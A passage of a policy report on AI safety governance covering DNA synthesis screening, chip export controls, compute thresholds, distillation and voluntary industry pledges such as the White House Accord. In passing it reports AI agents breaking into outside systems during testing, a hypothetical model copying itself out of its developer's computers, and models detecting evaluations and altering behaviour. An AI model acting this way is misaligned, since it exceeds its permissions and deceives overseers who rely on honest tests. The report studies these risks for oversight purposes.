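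The case also fits Hirshleifer's prediction that free riding is worst for best-shot goods. Whittaker describes open-source projects like PHP as massively underfunded, while big technology companies use the software without paying their share. AI also adds to the work. Between July and October, the security team published 15 confirmed flaws and sorted through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) sees the same incentive across AI safety. Resilience benefits many people a little, and the few who would have to pay for it invest too little.

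### Defences against disease

Disease surveillance looks for new pathogens in patients or wastewater. Early detection matters because outbreaks grow quickly. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier means finding it at about one-eleventh of the size (2^3.5 ≈ 11). One laboratory can identify the pathogen for the whole world, but only if somebody is looking where the outbreak begins.

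Developing a vaccine is a best-shot good, but stopping an epidemic with it requires a threshold share of people to take it. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity, and the vaccine blocks transmission completely, that share is 1 − 1/R, or 67% when R is 3 and 83% when R is 6. Protective equipment depends less on other people. A well-fitting N95 respirator, whose filter stops at least 95% of test particles, protects its wearer even if nobody else has one.

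### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories order custom DNA over the internet. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and passes suspicious orders to a human reviewer. Screening, like a software patch, works even against someone who uses an AI model from a developer that does not comply, because the model can suggest a sequence but cannot supply the DNA. However, screening by one supplier, unlike a patch, still leaves the attacker free to try another.

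Suppose four in five DNA suppliers screen orders perfectly. An attacker who picks one supplier at random and gives up if refused has a 20% chance of getting the DNA. With five random attempts, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will succeed every time. A refusal may still alert the police, so partial screening offers some protection. But screening needs every supplier to comply, even though it doesn't need any AI developer to.

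The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders, has estimated that they have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This industry estimate measures volume, but an attacker may need only one small order. Membership also doesn't guarantee that screening works. *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus ordered by Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT. The law did not forbid the sales, so the result reflects weak rules as well as weak screening.

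AI can make it easier to disguise harmful proteins from screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants and ran them through screening software. The software missed many at first, but after updates it caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to remain harmful. The test took place only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. The updates could help every supplier that uses the software, but they have no effect at suppliers that don't screen or in laboratories that make their own DNA on benchtop machines.

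### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that defenders usually have some time to prepare before a new AI capability spreads widely. She points out that the first developer to reach a capability spends heavily on computing power, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, so containing it would mean controlling more and more people. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, and wants governments and companies to use it for defence.

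If the buffer lasts B days and defenders need D days to find a flaw, repair it and distribute the fix, attackers with widely available models have D − B days to exploit it, or none if D is less than B. The 71 days between Calif's report and PHP's release were shorter than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail on cyber capabilities. D has no limit for the owner of an unsupported server who never upgrades.

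The buffer depends more on other developers than the defences themselves do. It exists only while those who have the capability restrict it, and a frontier developer would eliminate it by publishing its model's weights immediately. The buffer also helps defenders only if they get early access. The PHP Foundation had some early access, scanning PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 and later joining OpenAI's programme.

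To use the time better, Mengesha proposes that AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file plans with a public authority for what they would do if a specified danger appeared. The authority would look for gaps and for responses that depend on one another. PHP's arrangement with the big hosts was a small version of this, and it mostly held until details of the flaws leaked the day before the release.

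### Attacks with no affordable defence

A defender may have to protect millions of targets from an attacker who needs only one opening. This can put the defender in the losing position in Varian's model of attack and defence. The problem is worst for a new and highly contagious pathogen. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. An outbreak that doubles every four days would double 25 times in 100 days, turning one infection into 33 million if nothing slowed the spread.

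Respirators and distancing could slow an outbreak, but a country would need to stockpile the equipment beforehand, and a buffer of a few months leaves little time to build factories. Even Mengesha, who wants much more investment in resilience, accepts that prevention has the higher expected value against risks to human survival.

Defences at the target also cannot stop a developer from losing control of its own system. The developer has given that system computing power, access to its code and permission to act, and patching a hospital's software takes none of these away. Stronger security at the Medicare portal would not have stopped OpenAI's agent from trying to break in. Mengesha considers a harder case, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself further, and finds that current company policies have no explicit plan for it. Other organisations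 could protect the systems that such a copy tries to enter, but stopping it would mean finding every computer it runs on.

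## Export controls on AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a government that controls the supply can limit what developers build without their consent. The United States has tried this with China since October 2022, when its Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips there. The stated purpose is national security, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a geopolitical effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models. AI safety was never the main aim, but the controls are the largest trial so far of a measure that binds developers who never agreed to it.

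### From lithography machines to the cloud

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. A factory, usually one of TSMC's, uses them to make processors that Nvidia or another company has designed. Each processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres and rent them out.

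| Stage | Main suppliers | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Making the processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | US |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | US |

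A country that wants to make its own chips needs all the inputs, so the scarcest one limits its output. If Sⱼ is the number of chips for which the country can get enough of input j, it can make min(S₁, …, Sₙ) chips. Under this weakest-link rule, output stays low if the suppliers of one essential input refuse to sell, even when everyone else keeps selling. But nearly all the suppliers of that input must refuse, because the country can combine whatever the others provide.

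The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips that foreign companies make with American technology or software. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to ship an advanced AI chip to a Chinese customer, although neither company is American. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. A dozen or so companies and a handful of governments can therefore restrict thousands of buyers. Judging by the structure of the supply chain, chip controls are among the measures that work when only a minority of actors comply, provided that the minority holds most of the capability.

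According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 10% figure is about double the share Epoch AI gave for computing power owned by Chinese companies, and smuggled chips could explain much of the difference.

### Smuggling, renting, building and copying

Smugglers often buy chips through a front company in a third country and forward them to China, where selling them is legal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about as much computing power as SpaceXAI had, and about a third of China's total. The flow roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025.

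Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling to China combines two calculations. The first uses indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legitimate channels, about half of them in a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public and allows for some false allegations, which gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. Both figures are uncertain. The share of smuggling that becomes public, for example, could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. But trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

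A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad. *Diversion and resale* describes this as generally legal at the time and leaves it out of the smuggling total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available for commercial rent. China's share of that market is much harder to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate that China uses 2.7 million H100-equivalents of computing power in total, including Western cloud services.

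In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of using both routes. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand, probably for training (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

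China's own production is growing but still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. One Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if they made nothing else. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast because processors are not the scarce input. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, which could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese memory. The three foreign memory makers therefore matter more to Huawei's near-term output than the processor factories do.

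The remaining way around the controls is distillation, which can make up for missing chips. A developer puts large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets some of the benefit of computing power that someone else paid for. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale and switching between methods of access to avoid detection. Chip suppliers can't prevent distillation, so the developers of strong models have to spot and block the customers who do it. If one developer is careless, those customers can distill its model instead.

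The US government also sometimes licenses sales, in which case a supplier's compliance achieves little. It decided to authorise exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the previous generation. IFP, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on that generation in December 2025.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against renting. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster sets out the main terms:

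- A seller needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Computing power becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one.
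- The requirement also covers chips already abroad, if their owner later transfers them or begins to rent them to such customers.
- Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

The limit is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s. It is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a common legal definition of a frontier training run.

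Enforcement is harder because a Chinese developer could spread its work over unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in each, although training one large model that way would be slow. It could also rent computing power through a front company, since the rule depends on what the seller knows. ChinaTalk argues that the United States needs identity checks like those banks perform on their customers. The rule would then depend on compliance by many cloud companies in many countries, as well as by a few chip designers.

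Most claims about its effects are still forecasts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each new model were still as far behind the American leaders at release as before, a one-year gap would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The lag would grow further if each new model were also weaker at release.

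Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, planned to release a much larger model in November but missed the date. One of the newspaper's sources attributes part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation at American companies, and thinks the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, Z.ai has already made up for some of the shortage with better engineering.

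### How quickly better algorithms replace missing chips

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is the score, F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of extra computing power and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k = 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

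If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with one k-th of the necessary computing power (k now stands for the size of the shortage) has to wait

t = ln k / ln g years

For a tenfold shortage and a sixfold annual improvement, t is 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table shows how much t depends on the rate of improvement.

| Shortage | Requirement halves each year | Falls sixfold | Falls fiftyfold |
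|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 100 times | 80 months | 31 months | 14 months |

The range matters because Ho and colleagues are very unsure how fast algorithms improve. Their estimates run from no improvement, in which case a shortage would be permanent, to a factor of 50. They also assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

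The formula also assumes that the restricted developer gets each new method immediately but never gets more chips. The delay would be longer if the leading companies kept their methods secret, and shorter if the developer got more chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the restricted developer's supply grew that fast, its tenfold shortage would delay it by ten months instead of 15.

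By this arithmetic, stricter enforcement against China would have modest value. Smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power, so without them its total would have been smaller by a factor of 1.5. At the sixfold rate, that is a delay of less than three months. If the national shares of computing power, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, captured the whole American advantage, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind. But the lags measured for open-weight models in 2026 were mostly between three and seven months. Distillation and rented chips may explain the difference, or Chinese companies may concentrate their chips on fewer models. National shares are also a poor guide to how much computing power any one company can use.

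### Legal thresholds based on computing power

Some laws use computing power to decide which developers they cover. A developer can calculate how many operations training will take before it starts, but has to test the finished model to find out what the model can do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

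On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any training run above that number.

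Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But if progress continues at sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only 15 months of it. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring in more and smaller developers, so a rule that at first covered a few large companies would come to depend on the compliance of many developers.

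*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replies that a disclosure about "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and new methods make training three times as efficient, a copy would still need 10²⁶ operations.

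Export controls are weakened less than thresholds are, because they limit a developer's whole stock of chips and not just one training run. About 25,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in under four months, and that number of chips is less than 4% of the median estimate for smuggled chips. No plausible control could deny China a single run of that size. But developers also need chips for experiments, generating training data and serving customers, so a shortage makes them choose between these uses. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

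### Time gained and cooperation lost

Supporters of chip controls can point out that a delay of even a few months gives defenders more time to adapt. The benefit depends on how the leading companies use that time, because the controls do not limit American developers. If a company uses its lead to train models faster, everyone has no more time to prepare than without the controls, and possibly less.

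Controls may also give the United States something to bargain with. It could offer China chips in return for inspections or limits on dangerous models. The offer keeps its value as long as China can't make comparable chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Selling China chips for commercial or diplomatic reasons leaves the United States with less to offer.

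Critics reply that denying chips gives China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, after which the chokepoints would no longer work. There is some evidence for this. When Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. But China had already set targets in 2015 for making its own semiconductors, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy. The effect also depends on which products a government restricts. Withholding finished chips leaves Huawei with a protected market, while withholding memory and lithography machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply that market. Withholding only the chips would therefore encourage China's chip industry.

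It is harder to estimate how much export controls hurt cooperation. An agreement to limit open-weight models needs China's participation, and a government under export controls may suspect that any safety proposal is another attempt to keep it behind. But a country that is behind also has a reason to welcome a general slowdown, because it would give up less than the leader. A delay of about a year isn't worth losing an agreement that is within reach, but the controls put much less at risk if no agreement is likely anyway.

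### Denying chips and supervising their use

Export controls deny chips based on who the customer is. Under the November rule, a Chinese group studying alignment faces the same limit as one building tools for cyberattacks, while an American company can use the same chips for either purpose. Such a rule could not have prevented the break-in at the Medicare portal, because OpenAI is not one of its targets.

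A government could instead supply the chips and set conditions on their use. It might require secure data centres, identity checks on customers or reports of large training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the purpose of every workload, and some researchers hope to build chips that could help verify an agreement. The November rule uses this approach in a small way, since American companies in the five newly restricted countries can still receive chips without a licence if the seller reports the transaction.

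Denying customers chips requires only the suppliers to comply, and it works even when the customers are unwilling. Supervising how chips are used requires the owner to cooperate or the supplier to keep some control after the sale, so it can't cover smuggled chips or those that Huawei makes. But supervision can cover the American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, and it can distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones.

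The threat of being refused future chips can also support supervision. An owner that breaks the conditions may keep the chips it already has, but IFP notes that developers have used each past generation to train frontier models for only about four years. A company that wants to stay near the frontier will therefore need to buy from the same few suppliers again.

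## Outside testing under voluntary pledges

Outsiders can usually test an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access, whereas a government can refuse to license a chip without the buyer's agreement. Developers have mostly promised this access in voluntary pledges, which carry no legal penalty for refusing to sign or for breaking a promise.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as find flaws in software, or what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. It can serve as a warning to everyone, or as a gate that a model must pass before release. Far fewer developers need to comply for a warning to work than for a gate to work.

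### Warnings and gates

If testers discover that one company's model can break into hospital networks, hospitals everywhere can start to prepare. Rivals tend to reach the same capability within months, so the result also gives warning of models that nobody has tested yet. A published finding about a capability is therefore close to a best-shot good. Extra tests still help, because any single test can miss a dangerous ability. If each independent test has a 40% chance of exposing one, three tests give a 78% chance of a warning (1 − 0.6³) and five give 92%.

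Findings about behaviour carry over less well, because how a model behaves depends on how its developer trained it. A worrying result for Claude is therefore only weak evidence about Gemini. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) also notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A good result may mean only that the model detected the test.

A gate restrains only the developer that accepts it. OpenAI in effect applied one to itself when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, while its rivals kept selling their models. As in the five-developer example, each additional gate reduces the risk of accidents, but gates do little to prevent misuse until nearly every capable developer has one. These classifications are inferences from how tests work, since Blomquist and colleagues classify only the joint development of assessment standards.

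The US government has so far chosen to rely on early warnings. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### The White House Accord

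On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Several of them had recently admitted that their models had got into outside systems during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories promised for frontier models:

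1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
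4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The outside auditor in the third layer examines the company's controls rather than testing its models, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company monitors its models well without learning what the models can do. The Accord's four layers also don't require anyone to publish the findings, so the public may not be warned of a problem, and they don't bar a company from releasing a model after a bad audit.

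The AI accord signed by top tech firms includes no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The French lawyer Eric Barbry, interviewed by AFP in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish companies that failed to comply. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures.

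A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the Accord. It told the companies in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met all six signatories and agreed the first dates with them:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
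| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement, because journalists can at least ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But a company can meet the most important deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

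### Who signed and who stayed out

The Accord had two important predecessors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. The signatories included all the leading American developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

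The other predecessor is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code describes one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on every provider in the European market. For the most capable models, signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. They also agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. This commitment can stop a model, though the developer makes the first judgement. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

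The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. They promise ways to shut models down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement. The US treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

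The last column below gives the signatories' share of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for the five largest American developers at the end of 2025. Computing power is a rough stand-in for capability.

| Pledge | Signed, among the five | Notable absences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Alibaba | 100% |
| EU code | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI (safety chapter) | Meta | 84% |
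| White House Accord | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers | 100% |
| Paris Call | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google, Meta, xAI, all Chinese developers | 48% |

These shares look better than they should because all five developers are American. The Accord covers almost every developer that might reach a dangerous capability first, which is the coverage a warning requires. Gates based on the Accord would work only until a developer outside it, such as Z.ai or Moonshot, caught up.

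Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the Accord and circulated the draft, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). He described it as something "the whole industry could come to". A pledge that every company must sign can be no stricter than the least willing company will accept. The EU code was stricter, and Meta did not sign it. The Paris Call is an exception because it requires little but still has the lowest coverage, perhaps because the US government did not join.

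A refusal also reduces protection less under the EU code than it would under the Accord. Meta still has to obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does, whereas a company that leaves the Accord has no remaining obligations. The Act allows regulators to fine providers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Which promises companies kept

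The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from an earlier set of eight commitments, which the Biden White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using documents the companies had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

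The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30, and Apple did worst, with four. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
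| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and the researchers counted them as compliant. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, more than for any other commitment. The two figures for weight security appear to differ because Palantir has no points in one part of the paper and full marks in another. By either figure, companies showed less evidence for weight security than for any other commitment. Some of them may have good security and good reasons not to describe it.

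Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, is the commitment closest to outside testing. Eight of the 16 companies showed that they had used outside red-teamers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the dangers named in the commitment, and only those two had agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute direct access to their models.

However, an average over companies exaggerates the problem, because Adobe or Salesforce skipping a test for biological weapons matters much less than OpenAI skipping one. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes most of the leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Thorough tests at two of the most capable companies may be enough for a warning, but the gaps at the others would matter much more for a gate.

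Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Companies seem to have kept the promises that required little of them or helped them sell, as one would expect from the alignment tax.

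Companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a policy somewhat more often. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies by December 2025, when twenty companies had signed. The list included ten of the original sixteen signatories. It did not include Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 later led the open-weight models in cyber capability. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for holding back a release. Passing a test proves little unless the test draws out a model's full abilities, but only seven policies included a commitment to test this way.

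Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged the quality of twelve frontier safety policies against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural for such a young field. Their more serious finding is that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

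### Evaluator shopping

Under the Accord, each company hires its own outside auditor, so it can look for the one most likely to approve its models, a practice called *evaluator shopping*. Suppose a competent auditor wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. A company that quietly tries five such auditors and publishes only the best result has a 41% chance of getting a dangerous model passed (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. If one of the five is lenient, that auditor's approval is all the company needs. Auditors who want repeat business also have a reason to become more lenient, so the least careful auditor can set the standard for the whole market.

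When the White House announced its first pledges in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology. Three years later, the signatories of the Accord had agreed to have an auditor, but they could still choose the auditor themselves.

Anthropic's proposed remedy is part of a framework for US legislation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the main terms. The rules would cover developers above the company's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months, each would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed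 unacceptable risk, so test results could stop a release.

Assigning auditors removes the reward for leniency, because pleasing a client no longer brings an auditor more work. Ratings can reward accuracy if the rater can find out what an auditor missed. Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this approach. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment in which some factories received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their work. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

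AI models are harder to recheck than chimneys. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so a system that assigns evaluators might not have many to choose from. The system also needs someone with the authority to reject a developer's choice of evaluator. The six signatories could voluntarily give a common body that authority, but a company that disliked its evaluator could then leave.

### A step towards law or a replacement for it

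The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as steps to take "now" while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The companies said they would keep the pledges until rules on the same issues took effect. A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the pledges formally remained.

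Other legislatures did build on voluntary practice. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which is close to what companies promised in Seoul. Companies that had already published one had less reason to oppose the law, and could gain from it if it held their rivals to the same requirements. Despite his doubts about punishment, Barbry thinks companies can't simply ignore voluntary codes while demands for regulation are growing.

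Critics of the Accord suspect that it is meant to quiet demands for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. More than 20 countries had called for both eight days before the signing, but the United States, Britain, China, Russia and France did not join them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had raised similar suspicions decades earlier.

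The signatories and the administration disagree about whether the Accord is only a first step. Its text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Amodei called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the goal as already achieved.

Experience in California and the EU suggests that pledges can make a law easier to write once a legislature wants one. There is little sign that pledges make legislatures want one, and in Washington an administration that opposes regulation can offer the Accord instead. Even if a legislature does act, its law can have the same faults as the pledges. If the law requires a company to follow its own framework, and the framework is as vague as those Stelling and colleagues examined, a regulator will struggle to prove a breach.

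## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A company can also make parts of its safety framework depend on what its competitors do. A *conditional commitment* is a promise that applies only if other named actors do something comparable. It lets a company offer a burdensome safeguard without the risk of being the only one to adopt it, but it also gives the company a reason to omit the safeguard when a rival has none. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have such clauses, and in writing them they have begun to sort their safeguards by who else must comply.

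### Anthropic reverses its starting point

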